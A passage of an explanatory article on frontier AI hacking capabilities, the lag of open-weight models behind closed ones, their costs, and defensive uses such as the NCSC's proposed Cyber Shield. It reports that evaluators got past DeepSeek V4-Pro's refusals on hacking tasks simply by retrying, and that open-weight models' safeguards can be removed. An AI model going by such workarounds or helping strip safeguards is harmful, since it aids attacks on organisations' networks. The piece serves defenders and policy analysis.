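Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks on their own. An older analysis might have accepted an obscure weakness because only a very skilled team would find it. That assumption is much less safe if an agent can search for such weaknesses cheaply.

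Much of Haigh's practical advice is about closing routes that attackers already know. Organisations should disconnect services that don't need the internet, keep track of the rest and who owns them, and fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. They should protect administrator accounts and use passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys, or, failing that, require a second proof of identity. They should take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. Until then, he says, they should assume that an intruder may already be inside any of these systems that face the internet.

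The rest of the advice also works against routes that nobody has foreseen. Continuous monitoring can catch an intruder on any path, a plan for isolating parts of the network limits what the intruder can reach, and tested backups help an organisation recover however the attack happened. Owners in the group of 700 have most to gain from the first set of measures, which includes patching. Those who have already taken these measures will probably gain more from monitoring, isolation and backups than from another round of patching.

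Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new but said it is now more urgent. New Zealand's NCSC gave similar guidance in June in *Frontier AI* (2026), which called effective security controls the best line of defence as people keep discovering new vulnerabilities.

### When will anyone be able to download such a model?

OpenAI can restrict who uses Astra for hacking, monitor those users and ban them. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these controls is perfect, but developers lose most of them when they release an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. AISI points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few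 times.

Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to arrive during 2027, based on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to six months. AISI's July analysis puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would mean a comparable open-weight model arrives between January and early April 2027.

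The later end of that period is the better guess for finding attack paths. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking exercises but nearly seven months behind on the cyber ranges, where an agent has to plan a long attack. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than exercises. It also warns that the figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If open-weight models don't repeat them, Haigh's estimate could be too early.

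Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model did worse than the other two on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. For now, the low prices mostly help people who replay known attacks. Owners of hardened networks would have much more reason to worry if a cheap open-weight model could also discover new attack paths.

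### Who gains first from the same ability?

An owner can use the same kind of agent to find new paths and close them before an attacker finds them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on how AI could help defenders harden systems and detect threats. It suggests using AI to map complex attack paths. Those maps could supplement the ones from tools such as BloodHound by adding routes that the tools don't recognise.

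Defenders have some advantages. They can show the agent their source code and settings, start it from any account, and let it work without having to avoid detection. They may also get the best models first. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as time to prepare.

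Whether that time is enough depends mainly on how quickly owners can make repairs. Suppose a network has five unlisted routes, the owner's agent finds one per run, and each repair takes two weeks because somebody has to check that it doesn't break anything. If each run costs as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the search costs only $840, but the repairs take ten weeks, which fits within a four-month lead. With twenty such routes, the repairs would take 40 weeks, longer than a seven-month lead. An owner could save time by repairing steps that several routes share, or by making several repairs at once.

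British officials are fairly optimistic about defensive use. Paul Chichester of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that government teams were finding vulnerabilities that "would have taken weeks or months to find" (Expert Insights, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*). Richard Horne, the centre's chief executive, thinks using AI to find software flaws could have a positive effect in the longer term if technology suppliers use it too (Digital Watch, *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*).

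This optimism applies most clearly to flaws that a supplier can fix for every customer at once. Each owner needs access to a capable agent, and people who can act on its findings, to close unlisted attack paths. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that kept pace with the threat and a large proportion that became more vulnerable. Owners of hardened networks will probably benefit first, because they already have staff who can assess and fix an obscure permission error. An organisation that still has reused passwords is unlikely to be running agents to find more obscure flaws.

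The NCSC plans to do some of this work centrally. *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Cyber Shield, a proposed system in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend the network in real time. The system would scan networks across the country and make some repairs without human help. The plan covers government networks and critical national infrastructure, so most private companies would still have to find and close their own unlisted paths.
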